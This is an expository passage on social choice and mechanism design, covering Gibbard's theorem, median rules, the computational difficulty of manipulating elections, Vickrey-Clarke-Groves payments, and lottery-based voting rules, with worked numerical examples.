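A game form is *straightforward* if every player has a dominant action, whatever her preferences. Gibbard's theorem is that a straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator, who can force any of those outcomes.

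The proof turns the game form into a voting rule. Each person reports a ranking, and a clerk carries out an action that is dominant for someone with that ranking. Nobody can gain by reporting a false ranking, because the clerk would then carry out an action that serves that person no better. The voting rule is therefore strategy-proof, and the earlier theorem applies.

Approval voting shows what it means to have no dominant action. Suppose a voter prefers A to B and B to C, there are two other voters, and ties go to the option that comes first alphabetically:

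| What the other two approve | Winner if she approves only A | Winner if she approves A and B |
|---|---|---|
| One approves B, the other A and B | A | B |
| One approves C, the other B and C | C | B |

She should approve only A in the first case, and both A and B in the second. Both ballots are honest, since they fit her ranking, but she has to guess how the others will vote to choose between them. Gibbard's theorem therefore still applies to cardinal ballots, even though they can avoid Arrow's.

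### Rules that allow ties

John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz extended the theorem in 2000 to rules that may return several tied winners. Whether a voter gains then depends on how she compares sets of winners. One version of their result covers optimists, who judge a set by its best member, and pessimists, who judge it by its worst. Suppose there are at least three options, and each is the sole winner in some profile. If neither optimists nor pessimists can ever gain by misreporting, then there is a voter whose favourite is always among the winners.

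This is much weaker than a dictatorship. A rule that returns every option that at least one voter ranks first meets the conditions, and it gives all voters the same power. But it returns both A and B in the five-voter profile, so the committee still has to choose. Conitzer and Walsh describe other set-valued rules that are strategy-proof under different assumptions about how voters compare sets. They point out that the original theorem applies again if any fixed method is added to pick one winner from the set.

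### Medians with fixed ballots

The theorem assumes that voters may have any ranking. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same line, the group can ask each voter for her favourite point and choose the median. Moulin's phantom voters extend this to a whole family of rules. With n voters, add n − 1 phantom ballots at fixed points $p_1, \ldots, p_{n-1}$ and choose

$$\text{median}(t_1, \ldots, t_n, p_1, \ldots, p_{n-1}),$$

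where $t_i$ is the favourite that voter i reports. There are 2n − 1 ballots, an odd number, so there is always a single median.

No voter can gain by misreporting her favourite. Suppose a voter's favourite is to the left of the median m. If she reports m or any other point to its left, the median stays the same. If she reports a point to the right of m, the median stays the same or moves right, further from her favourite. The same argument, with left and right swapped, applies to voters whose favourite is to the right of m. A voter whose favourite is m already has what she wants.

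Averaging doesn't have this property. Suppose three voters want to spend 20, 30 and 70 on a project, and reports can range from 0 to 100:

| Who misreports | Reports | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20, 30, 70 | 40 | 30 |
| The voter who wants 30 | 20, 0, 70 | 30 | 20 |
| The voter who wants 70 | 20, 30, 100 | 50 | 30 |

Both of these voters can get closer to what they want by exaggerating under averaging, but under the median rule, exaggerating gives the first voter a worse result and leaves the second voter's result unchanged.

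Moulin proved that, among rules that use only voters' favourites, treat voters alike and satisfy Pareto, these medians are the only strategy-proof ones. That still leaves a lot of choice about where to place the phantoms. With both phantoms at 0, the result is the lowest of the three voters' requests, 20, and with both at 100 it is the highest, 70. With both at 50, spending moves away from 50 only if all three voters want to move it the same way.

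The group can't make voters' preferences single-peaked by accepting only single-peaked ballots. Conitzer and Walsh point out that this rule would just force some voters to misreport their preferences.

Medians also have limited use in more than one dimension. The three councillors, who judged budgets by straight-line distance, could take separate medians for roads and schools without giving anyone a reason to lie. But they would get (0, 0), Ann's favourite, although Bob and Carol both prefer (19, 19). If the councillors' preferred spending on roads depended on how much went to schools, someone could gain by lying even under this method. Kim Border and James Jordan showed in 1983 that once we allow such preferences, every strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity is a dictatorship.

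### Is manipulation hard to compute?

A rule that voters can manipulate in theory might still be safe in practice if they can't work out how. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) asked how hard it is for a voter who knows everyone else's ballot to find a ballot of her own that elects her chosen candidate.

For the Borda count, plurality and several other rules, a simple method works. The voter ranks her candidate first, then fills each lower place with any candidate who can take it without overtaking hers. In the five-voter profile, the other four ballots give A 4 points, B 6 and C 2. Ranking A first brings A to 6. Putting B second would raise B to 7, above A, so she puts C second and B last, which is the false ballot above.

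The method fails for a rule that chess organisations have used to break ties. A candidate's Copeland score is the number of pairwise contests it wins minus the number it loses. If candidates tie, the *second-order* rule adds up the Copeland scores of the opponents each has beaten, so moving one candidate down a ballot can help or hurt others who beat that candidate. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that manipulating this rule is *NP-complete*, although counting the votes remains easy. No known method is sure to solve NP-complete problems in a manageable time as they grow, and most computer scientists think that none exists.

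Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick acknowledged that their hardness result concerns the worst case. It shows that some elections are hard to manipulate, but not how many. With five candidates, a voter can try all 120 rankings. The three also accepted that a fast method that usually finds a successful manipulation would weaken their argument.

Researchers have since found such shortcuts, many of which Conitzer and Walsh review. Ranked-choice voting is also NP-hard to manipulate, but a single manipulator can use an algorithm whose worst-case running time grows roughly as $1.62^m$, where $m$ is the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, $1.62^m$ is about 15,500, compared with 2.4 quintillion possible rankings. In Walsh's experiments, the algorithm often found manipulations quickly even with hundreds of candidates. The Borda count is NP-hard for two voters to manipulate together, but a simple method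 succeeds with at most one more manipulator than necessary. Computational difficulty therefore gives little protection against strategic voting in ordinary elections.

### Neural networks trained to manipulate

These results mostly assume that the manipulator knows every other ballot. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested how well a voter could manipulate an election with information closer to an opinion poll. They trained over 100,000 small neural networks, of 26 sizes, to vote in simulated elections under eight voting methods, with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates.

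Each network received one voter's utilities for the candidates and one of six kinds of information, such as first-place totals, the winner under honest voting, or which candidate would win each pairwise contest. It chose a ranking to submit, from 720 possible rankings when there were six candidates. The researchers measured the average gain over honest voting as a share of the gap in utility between the voter's best and worst candidates. They compared this with the gain of an ideal manipulator who knew every ballot.

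The Borda method was highly manipulable even when the networks knew only the pairwise winners. Holliday and colleagues recall Borda's remark that his method was "intended for only honest men". First-place totals helped the networks much less. With six candidates, the networks could use them to profit against plurality voting but against hardly any other method.

Ranked-choice voting resisted the networks fairly well, though an ideal manipulator could exploit it more than some other methods. Networks that knew only who would win under honest voting achieved 30–40% of the ideal manipulator's gain. The most resistant methods overall were Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest, and Split Cycle, the cycle-breaking method that Holliday and Pacuit derived from their axioms. Under these two methods, networks with only that information gained almost nothing or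 did worse than by voting honestly.

The results also depended on how the researchers generated preferences. When voters and candidates had positions on a two-dimensional map, even the best networks couldn't gain by voting strategically under Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson's method, which repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores. When utilities were random, the networks learned to gain under all eight methods, including Nanson's, which is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow.

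Two of the researchers devised Split Cycle, but the much older Minimax did equally well, which makes it less likely that they chose a test to suit their own method. A larger limitation is that each election had only one strategic voter. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) proposes a similar test for language models.

In that benchmark (2026), a model receives a true ranking and everyone else's ballots, and an exact calculation shows whether a false ballot would have helped.

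### How often lying pays, and whether it does harm

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem establishes only that at least one manipulable profile exists. In an election with thousands of voters, one ballot almost never changes the result, so a single voter rarely has anything to gain from voting strategically. Conitzer and Walsh report that, for a large class of rules and under some assumptions about how votes vary, a coalition almost never has the power to change the winner if its size grows more slowly than the square root of the number of voters, and almost always does if it grows faster. As a rough guide, the threshold for a million voters is a coalition of about 1,000.

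Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz gave a more general answer in 2012. They showed that if a rule differs substantially from every strategy-proof rule, the share of profiles in which somebody can manipulate it may shrink as the numbers of voters and options grow, but no faster than an inverse power of those numbers, so such profiles do not become exponentially rare. The result assumes that every profile is equally likely, but real preferences follow patterns that could make manipulation more or less common.

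Manipulation may also do no harm. In the five-voter profile, the false ballot elects A, the Condorcet winner. But it can also go badly wrong when many people try it. Suppose 11 voters use the Borda count:

| Number of voters | True ranking | Reported ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A, B, C | A, C, B |
| 5 | B, A, C | B, C, A |
| 1 | C, A, B | C, A, B |

If everyone votes honestly, A gets 16 points, B gets 15 and C gets 2. If A's and B's supporters instead rank each other's candidate last, A gets 11 points, B gets 10 and C wins with 12, although 10 of the 11 voters like C least.

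Conitzer and Walsh describe less dramatic harms too. Under plurality voting, a widely liked candidate can lose because voters expect her to lose and vote for somebody else. Her low total then makes her look unpopular, which may discourage people from voting for her next time. Strategic voting also favours voters who are well informed about how others will vote, and it takes effort that everyone could save if nobody did it.

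## Payments that make honest reports worthwhile, 1961 to 1983

A voter faces no penalty for exaggerating on a ballot. If a group can collect money from its members, it can charge them for changing the result, and with the right charges nobody gains by misreporting. The economist William Vickrey worked out such charges for auctions in 1961, twelve years before Gibbard published the theorem that they get around. Abba Lerner had suggested that a state agency could make imperfect markets efficient through "counterspeculation", but Vickrey complained in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* that Lerner had not made clear how this would work.

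In a Vickrey auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If the two highest bids are 10 and 8, the winner pays 8. A bidder's own bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she wins, so she should bid exactly what the item is worth to her. Bidding more could change the result only by winning her the item at a price above its value to her, and bidding less only by losing it when she could have bought it for less than that value. Clarke, in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (1971), and Theodore Groves, in 1973, extended the idea to decisions that affect everyone.

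### The preferences that money rules out

With payments, an outcome consists of an option and an amount for each person to pay. The theory assumes *quasilinear utility*:

$$u_i = v_i(x) - p_i,$$

where $v_i(x)$ is the value of option x to person i in money and $p_i$ is what she pays. The values can be any numbers, so people may still rank the options themselves in any way. But they can't rank the outcomes in any way. Nobody would rather pay 10 for A than pay 5 for it, and nobody cares what other people pay. Someone who would pay 20 more for B than for A when A is free would also pay 20 more when A costs 1,000, because money matters to her equally however much she has left.

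Quasilinear utility is therefore a restriction on preferences, like single-peakedness, and it excludes most rankings. Suppose there are two options, A and B, and a person may have to pay 0, 10 or 20. The six possible outcomes can be ranked in 720 ways without ties, but only six of those rankings fit quasilinear utility. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that all 720 are possible, so it doesn't apply.

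### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism

Each person reports a value for every option. Write $\hat v_i(x)$ for the value that person i reports, which may differ from her true value. The group chooses the option with the highest total:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \sum_i \hat v_i(x).$$

It then charges each person the loss that her presence causes the others:

$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x) - \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x^*).$$

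This is the highest total the others could have had without her, minus the total they actually get. It is never negative, and it is zero if the group would have chosen the same option without her.

To see why honesty is a dominant strategy, put this payment into person i's utility:

$$u_i = \Big[v_i(x^*) + \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x^*)\Big] - \max_x \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x).$$

The last term depends only on what the others report, so her report can't change it. She therefore wants the group to choose the option that maximises the part in brackets, which is her true value plus everyone else's reported values. If she reports honestly, the group will choose that option. This holds even if the others lie.

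Taking part honestly also never leaves anyone worse off than staying at home. If person i stayed at home, the group would choose the best option for the others and she would pay nothing. When she takes part honestly, the total for the chosen option is at least as high as the total for the option chosen without her, so her utility is at least as high too. By Moulin's theorem, voting rules that always elect Condorcet winners can't guarantee this with four or more options.

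### What Ann, Bob and Cat pay

Suppose project A is worth 30 more than project B to Ann, while B is worth 20 more than A to Bob and 25 more to Cat. B wins by 45 to 30.

| Person | Others' total for A | Others' total for B | Choice without this person | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 45 | B | 0 |
| Bob | 30 | 25 | A | 5 |
| Cat | 30 | 20 | A | 10 |

Bob gains nothing by claiming to care less. He still pays 5 if he claims any amount above 5, and if he claims less than 5, A wins, so he saves 5 but loses a project worth 20 to him. Ann could make A win by claiming more than 45, but she would then pay 45 for something worth 30 to her. Tideman and Tullock applied Clarke's method to choices like this one in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* and called it a "bizarre" tax.

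However, two people can gain by lying together. If Bob and Cat each claim 100, B would still win if either claim were removed, so neither pays anything. This would work even if B were worth only 1 to each of them. Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* gives a similar case with two radio spectrum licences. One company will pay $2 billion for the pair, and two others value a single licence at $0.5 billion each. If these two each bid $2 billion for one licence, they win both and pay nothing. A single company could do the same by bidding under two names.

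Such a pact can lose its members money if others exaggerate too. If Ann claims 150, B still wins by 200 to 150, but Bob and Cat each pay 50, which is more than B is worth to either of them.

### Where the money goes

In total, B is worth 15 more than A, and Bob and Cat pay 15 between them. If the group throws this money away, its members together are no better off than if they had chosen A without payments. They could give the money to outsiders, but they can't simply share it among themselves, because that would reward lying. If each gets a third, Ann receives 5 when she is honest. If she claims 44 instead of 30, B still wins, but Bob now pays 19 and Cat pays 24, so Ann's share rises to more than 14.

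Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that no cleverer refund solves the problem. Take any mechanism that always chooses the option with the highest total value and makes honesty a dominant strategy. Given the others' reports, it in effect offers each person a price for every option. These prices can't depend on her own report, or she would make whichever report got her the option most cheaply. And since she must end up with the best option for the whole group whatever her values are, the difference between the prices of two options must equal the difference in their value to the others. Her payment therefore has the form

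$$p_i = h_i(\hat v_{-i}) - \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x^*),$$

where $h_i$ can be any function of the others' reports $\hat v_{-i}$.

Now suppose Ann and Bob have inherited a painting and must decide who keeps it. The person who values it more should have it, so the total value of the outcome is the higher of their two values. Their payments cancel out only if

$$h_{Ann}(\text{Bob's value}) + h_{Bob}(\text{Ann's value}) = \text{the higher value}.$$

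Their values could be anything, but 10 and 30 are enough to produce a contradiction. If we add this equation for the case where both values are 10 to the one where both are 30, the right-hand sides total 40. For the two cases where one value is 10 and the other is 30, they total 60. But the left-hand sides have the same total both times, because each sum includes each function evaluated once at 10 and once at 30. A longer version of this argument gives the same result for more people.

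### Honesty on average

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that the budget can balance if telling the truth only has to be each person's best choice on average, when she expects the others to be honest and knows how likely their possible values are. The group charges her the average loss her report causes the others and pays that money to them.

Suppose Ann's and Bob's values for the painting are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If Ann reports r, she takes the painting from Bob whenever his value is below r, which costs him $r^2/200$ on average. She pays him that amount, and he pays her the same kind of charge for his own report. No money is left over. If the painting is worth a to her, reporting r gives her the painting with probability r/100, so apart from Bob's payment to her, she can expect

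$$\frac{ar}{100} - \frac{r^2}{200},$$

which is highest when r = a.

But honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. Suppose Ann values the painting at 60 and learns that Bob will report 90. If she reports 60, she pays him 18 and he gets the painting. If she reports 91 instead, she pays about 41 and gets a painting worth 60 to her. The method also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities, which the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism doesn't.

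The method can also fail if people can refuse to take part. Suppose Bob already owns the painting and it is worth 100 to him. Under this scheme he would keep it, pay Ann 50 and receive 16.7 from her on average. That would leave him with 66.7, less than the 100 he would have if he stayed out.

Suppose a buyer and a seller each know only their own value, and the ranges of their possible values overlap. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism can then ensure that they trade exactly when the buyer's value is higher, that both are willing to take part, and that nobody has to subsidise them. This is true even if honesty only has to be each person's best choice on average.

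Vickrey had seen part of this problem in 1961. He warned that an agency using his scheme in a market with both buyers and sellers would have to pay the sellers more than it received from the buyers. If Ann values Bob's painting at 70 and he values it at 40, she pays 40 and he receives 70, so someone else has to provide the other 30. *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* (Rothkopf, 2007) reports that Vijay Krishna and Motty Perry later showed that no other fully efficient process needs a smaller subsidy. In the painting example, the subsidy averages 16.7 over the possible valuations.

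Without a subsidy, the parties miss some worthwhile trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated that when both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the best unsubsidised mechanism lets Ann buy the painting only if she values it at least 25 more than Bob does. This achieves 84% of the possible gains from trade.

### Only weighted sums survive

So far the group has wanted the option with the highest total value, but it might prefer another rule, such as maximin, which favours the worst off. Kevin Roberts showed in 1979 that payments can make honest reports worthwhile under few rules. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, call his theorem the quasilinear-utility counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

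Suppose there are at least three options, each of which wins in some profile, and people's values may be any numbers. If some system of payments makes honesty a dominant strategy, then the rule must choose an option that maximises

$$\sum_i k_i v_i(x) + C_x,$$

where the weights $k_i$ are fixed, none is negative and at least one is positive, and $C_x$ is a fixed bonus or penalty for each option. If only one person has a positive weight, that person is a dictator who chooses from a fixed price list. If the rule must treat all options alike, the bonuses disappear.

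Maximin fails because quasilinear preferences depend only on how much more a person would pay for one option than for another. If Ann values A at 30 and B at 0, values of 130 and 100 describe the same preferences. Suppose Bob's values are 40 and 50. Maximin then chooses A if Ann reports the first pair and B if she reports the second, so she can pick the winner by choosing whether to add 100 to both numbers. Charging her 30 more for A than for B would make her indifferent between the two reports, but someone who would pay 31 more for A would still prefer the report that makes A win.

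This is the same information as in Sen's case of comparable units, where d'Aspremont and Gevers had found that only the sum of utilities meets their conditions. Mishra and Sen used this connection to prove that an honest rule that treats options alike implicitly ranks every possible list of people's values, and that it must rank them by a weighted sum.

The theorem requires values to be unlimited. If everyone knows that all values lie between 0 and 1, other rules are possible, and Mishra and Sen describe one for two people and three options. But they prove that, even with such limits, a rule that treats all options alike must use a weighted sum.

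### When money doesn't matter equally

People's budgets limit what they can pay. Suppose Cat has 30 to spend and would pay 25 more for B than for A if A were free. If A costs 25, she can pay only 5 more for B. Sinn (1986), in *Sufficient Conditions for a Vanishing Clarke Tax*, points out that the tax takes no account of a person's budget and might bankrupt her.

Ausubel and Milgrom call quasilinear utility a "very restrictive" assumption and show how a budget can destroy the incentive to be honest. In their example, a company values one licence at $1 billion and two at $2 billion, but can bid at most $1.2 billion. A rival bids $800 million for one licence. A third company may bid $1.1 billion for one or not bid. If it doesn't bid, the first company should bid $1.2 billion for the pair and less than $400 million for a single licence, so that it wins both. If the third company bids $1.1 billion,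 the first should bid more than $800 million for a single licence, so no bid is best in both cases.

Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, found exactly how far preferences can depart from this assumption. The extra amount a person would pay for one option over another must not depend on the price of the less valuable one. If this condition holds, the mechanism still works with people's willingness to pay in place of their values. But suppose there are at least three options, all quasilinear preferences are possible, and all but one of the people might also have at least one kind of preference that violates the condition. Suppose also that the mechanism must involve no chance, allow every option to win, never pay anyone, and never leave anyone worse off than with her least favourite option for free. Then only a dictatorship with fixed prices ensures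 that no one can gain by lying.

Ma and colleagues show that, even without the last two of these requirements, only dictatorships remain if each person may lose utility at either of two rates per pound paid, depending on the option. This holds however close the two rates are. But the result concerns mechanisms under which no one can ever gain by lying. If the rates are almost the same and the payments are moderate, people can gain very little by lying under the ordinary mechanism, so a group that can tolerate small incentives to lie can still use it.

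### Whose pounds count

The mechanism adds up the amounts people would pay, so it treats a pound as equally important whoever pays it. This is an interpersonal comparison, and it favours the rich. Suppose Ann becomes wealthy and would now pay 60 for A, although she cares about it no more than before. A wins by 60 to 45, and Ann pays 45. That money can't go to Bob and Cat as compensation, because they would then exaggerate to increase her payment.

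Quasilinear utility doesn't justify this comparison. It means that each person values every extra pound equally, however many she has, but it doesn't imply that one person's pound matters as much as another's. It is also inconsistent with the premise of the redistribution argument that Robbins criticised, that money matters less to people as they get richer. If that premise is true, large differences in wealth make both the theory and the comparison less accurate.

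Roberts's theorem does allow unequal weights. If Bob and Cat each count double, B wins by 90 to 60. Dividing each person's charge by that person's weight keeps honest reporting in everyone's interest, so Bob pays 5 and Cat pays 10, as before. But somebody has to choose the weights without using the reports, which means judging how much a pound matters to each person.

Even in auctions between companies, the winner can be the bidder who can raise the most money rather than the one who values the item most. Rothkopf advised a bidder who valued a spectrum licence at $85 million but could raise only $65 million. The bidder stopped at $65 million, and the seller could not tell that he valued the licence more highly.

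### Why organisations rarely use it

Rothkopf wrote in 2007 that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever used the general mechanism in real commerce. One reason is that the seller may earn very little. In another of Ausubel and Milgrom's examples, one company will pay $2 billion for two licences together, and two others will each pay $2 billion for one. The two others win and pay nothing, because the total value going to the other bidders would have been no higher if either winner had stayed away. If one of the winners had stayed away, the seller would have received $2 billion. Ausubel and Milgrom show that this can't happen if every bidder sees the items as substitutes, so that a higher price for one never reduces her demand for another.

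The mechanism is also demanding for bidders, who have 1,023 possible packages to value when there are ten different items. Finding the best allocation is NP-complete in general. Bidders also may not want to reveal their true values. In an example of Rothkopf's, a builder wins a government contract with an honest bid of $100 million when the next-lowest is $150 million. He is due $50 million in profit, but if the bids are public, his banks, suppliers and unions all know it and can demand a share. A dishonest seller can also exploit the rules. If the top two bids in an ordinary Vickrey auction are $15 and $10, the seller can add a false bid of $14 and collect $4 more.

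Online advertising has been an important exception. Varian and Harris (2014), in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice*, report that Facebook was using the VCG mechanism to sell advertisements, while advertising exchanges generally used ordinary Vickrey auctions. Google, where both worked, sold search advertisements through a related auction in which each advertiser's price depends on the next-highest bid, but bidding honestly isn't a dominant strategy. Google considered switching to VCG in 2002, but its engineers were too busy, VCG was harder to explain, and advertisers would have had to raise their bids.

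In 2012 Google began using a close variant of the mechanism to sell advertisements that match the text of a web page. By then it wanted to vary their layout, for example by showing one large advertisement instead of four small ones. Under the older auction, an advertiser's best bid depended on the layout, which she couldn't know in advance. The new auction only required her to report what a click was worth to her. Each click costs little compared with most advertisers' wealth, so quasilinear utility is probably a better approximation here than in a sale of spectrum licences.

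## Choosing by lottery, from 1977

Payments work only where money matters to everyone in much the same way. A group can use chance instead. If a rule produces a lottery over the options, a ballot can shift the odds without deciding the winner outright. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't cover such rules, because it assumes the ballots determine a single winner.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, worked out how much this helps. Let d be a rule that assigns a lottery to every profile P of rankings without ties, and let d(x, P) be the probability it gives to option x. Whether a voter gains from a false ballot now depends on how she weighs different chances, so Gibbard used von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The rule is strategy-proof if, for every voter i, every profile P, every false ranking $P'_i$ and every utility function $u_i$ that fits her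 true ranking,

$$\sum_x u_i(x)\,d(x, P) \ge \sum_x u_i(x)\,d\big(x, (P'_i, P_{-i})\big).$$

The rule uses only the voter's ranking, so an honest ballot must maximize her expected utility for every set of utilities that fits that ranking. It must therefore give her the best possible chance of getting her favourite, of getting one of her top two, and so on. If another ballot gave a better chance of getting one of her top two, a voter who valued those two at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0 would gain by lying.

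The simplest such rule draws one ballot at random and chooses its top option. In the five-voter profile, where three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, this rule gives A a 60% chance and B a 40% chance. A voter's ballot matters only if the group draws it, and an honest ballot then elects her favourite. Another rule draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. In the same profile, A wins if it is in the pair and B wins otherwise, so A has a two-thirds chance and B has a one-third chance.

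### Gibbard's theorem for lotteries

Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof lottery rule is a mixture of two kinds of rule. A *unilateral* rule depends on only one fixed voter's ballot. Under a *duple* rule, only two fixed options can win.

In the proof, a voter moves y up one place on her ballot, past x. Under a strategy-proof rule, this can only shift probability from x to y. If it changed the chance of a third option, it would also change the total chance of some group of options that fills the top places both before and after the move. A voter who cared only about whether the winner came from that group would then gain by reporting one of the two rankings when her true ranking was the other.

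If another voter swaps a different pair of neighbours on her own ballot, that pair leaves out x or y. Her swap doesn't change the chance of whichever is left out, whether or not the first voter has moved y up. The amount that shifts from x to y therefore depends only on the first voter's ballot and on how the others rank x against y. Gibbard showed that this amount is the sum of two parts. One depends only on the first voter's ballot and leads to unilateral rules. The other depends only on how everyone ranks x against y and leads to duple rules.

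Hugo Sonnenschein pointed out that, with at least three options, the mixture must be a *random dictatorship* if an option has no chance of winning when everyone prefers some other option to it. In a random dictatorship, a lottery picks a voter and her favourite wins. The mixture can't contain a duple rule, since that would elect x or y even when everyone prefers z to both. A unilateral rule looks at only one voter's ballot, and everyone else might agree with her, so it must elect her favourite. If the rule treats voters alike, each has the same chance of being picked.

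Gibbard's theorem also means that no strategy-proof lottery rule always elects the Condorcet winner, as Brandt, Lederer and Romen point out in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*. Drawing a ballot gives B a 40% chance in the five-voter profile, although A is the Condorcet winner. Drawing a pair elects the Condorcet winner only if the pair includes it, and the chance of that is 2/m with m options, or 20% with ten.

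Gibbard considered all these mixtures "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide. Using less chance doesn't solve the problem. Barbera (1977) proved in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance* that any rule that limits the role of chance and respects unanimity is either open to manipulation or dictatorial.

### The compromise nobody ranks first

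Suppose Ann's favourite is A and Bob's is B. Each values their own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0, and both value a compromise, M, at 0.9. If one of their ballots is drawn at random, M can't win, because neither ranks it first. Each therefore has an expected utility of 0.5, while M would give them both 0.9.

Gibbard used a case like this to prove that, with at least three options, a strategy-proof rule based on rankings must have an ordinary dictator if it never chooses a lottery when everyone would prefer another. A dictatorship meets this condition because any change from the dictator's favourite makes the dictator worse off. Random dictatorship doesn't meet it. It would also draw a ballot if M were worth only 0.1 to each voter, and in that case drawing a ballot would be better for both than choosing M.

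The group could ask Ann and Bob for their utilities, and draw a ballot unless both report that they prefer some third option to the draw. With their original utilities, honest reports lead to M, but under this rule Bob can sometimes gain by lying. Suppose instead that he values M at 1, B at 0.5 and A at 0. If he is honest, the draw is between A and M, and Ann prefers that draw to B, so Bob has an expected utility of 0.5. If he pretends that B is his favourite and that M is worth 0.9, M becomes the compromise and he gets it for certain.

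Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 that, even when people report utilities, random dictatorship is the only strategy-proof rule that meets a weak unanimity condition. *Strategy-Proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2007) gives a new proof, which assumes that people notice a difference in utility only if it is larger than some fixed amount.

### When voters are indifferent

Random dictatorship needs every voter to have a single favourite. If voters can be indifferent, the group can draw the ballots in random order and let each voter in turn keep only the remaining options she likes best. This is still strategy-proof, but it can be wasteful:

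| Voter | Likes best (tied) | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and C | B | D |
| 2 | A and D | B | C |
| 3 | B and C | A | D |
| 4 | B and D | A | C |

The first two ballots always settle the result. For example, if voter 1 comes first and voter 3 second, C wins. Over all possible orders, A and B each win a third of the time, and C and D each win a sixth. Every voter therefore has a one-half chance of getting one of her favorites and a one-sixth chance of getting her last choice. A coin toss between A and B would still give her a one-half chance of a favorite, but no chance of her last choice, so all four voters would prefer it whatever their exact utilities.

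*The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that every extension of random dictatorship to ballots with ties either allows this kind of waste or gives voters a reason to lie. Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt, Manuel Eberl and Christian Geist used a computer to help prove a more general result in 2018. With at least four voters and four options, no rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike can both avoid such waste and be strategy-proof.

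### Maximal lotteries

A group that accepts some manipulation may still have other reasons to choose by lottery. Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984 extended Condorcet's principle to lotteries by looking for one that no option beats on average.

Imagine a game in which two players each name an option without seeing the other's choice. The player whose option wins the majority vote between them collects the majority margin from the other player. If there is a Condorcet winner, both should name it. If there is a cycle, any predictable choice loses to something, so they should choose at random, as in rock–paper–scissors. Let m(x, y) be the majority margin of x over y. A *maximal lottery* gives each option x a probability p(x) such that

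$$\sum_x p(x)\,m(x,y) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every option } y.$$

A player who follows this lottery doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent names. Such a lottery always exists, by a theorem that von Neumann proved in 1928. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for training language models, including Nash learning from human feedback, which is based on a similar game.

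In the nine-voter profile that showed the conflict between Condorcet's principle and reinforcement, A beats B by 3, B beats C by 5 and C beats A by 1. The maximal lottery gives A a chance of 5/9, B 1/9 and C 3/9. We can check it against each option:

| Rival option | If the lottery picks A | If it picks B | If it picks C | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −3 | +1 | (0 − 3 + 3)/9 = 0 |
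| B | +3 | 0 | −5 | (15 + 0 − 15)/9 = 0 |
| C | −1 | +5 | 0 | (−5 + 5 + 0)/9 = 0 |

Giving all three options equal chances would fail this test, since A would beat that lottery by two thirds of a vote on average. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so B gets only 1/9 because the vote between A and C is close.

With this lottery, a voter can sometimes help her favourite by ranking it lower. Suppose five voters rank the options A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A and three rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 5 votes, B beats C by 5 and C beats A by 1, so the lottery gives A a chance of 5/11, B 1/11 and C 5/11. If one of the first five voters falsely ranks B above A, A's margin over B falls to 3, and the chances become 5/9 for A, 1/9 for B and 3/9 for C. Her favourite's chance has risen from 45% to 56%, and her last choice's has fallen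 from 45% to 33%.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) write in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that voters can't manipulate maximal lotteries when there is a Condorcet winner. This is true if a voter judges a lie only by whether it is more likely to get her something better than the Condorcet winner or something worse. Her one false ballot can make another option beat the winner only if she really prefers the winner to that option. The new lottery can be unbeaten only if those worse options are at least as likely as the ones she prefers to the winner.

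But she can still gain if she cares about how much she prefers one option to another. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, A, B, so A wins. If the second voter reports B, C, A, she creates Condorcet's cycle and each option gets a one-third chance. If B is worth 1 to her, A 0.1 and C 0, her expected utility rises from 0.1 to 0.37.

### Reinforcement and copies of an option

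Brandl and colleagues show that two conditions single out maximal lotteries:

- *Population-consistency*: if two separate groups both choose some lottery, the merged group must choose it too. This is a slightly weaker form of reinforcement.
- *Composition-consistency*: suppose that some options are variants of one another, meaning that they are next to each other on every ballot. Adding variants must not change the other options' chances. The variants must share their total chance in the proportions the rule would give them if they were the only options.

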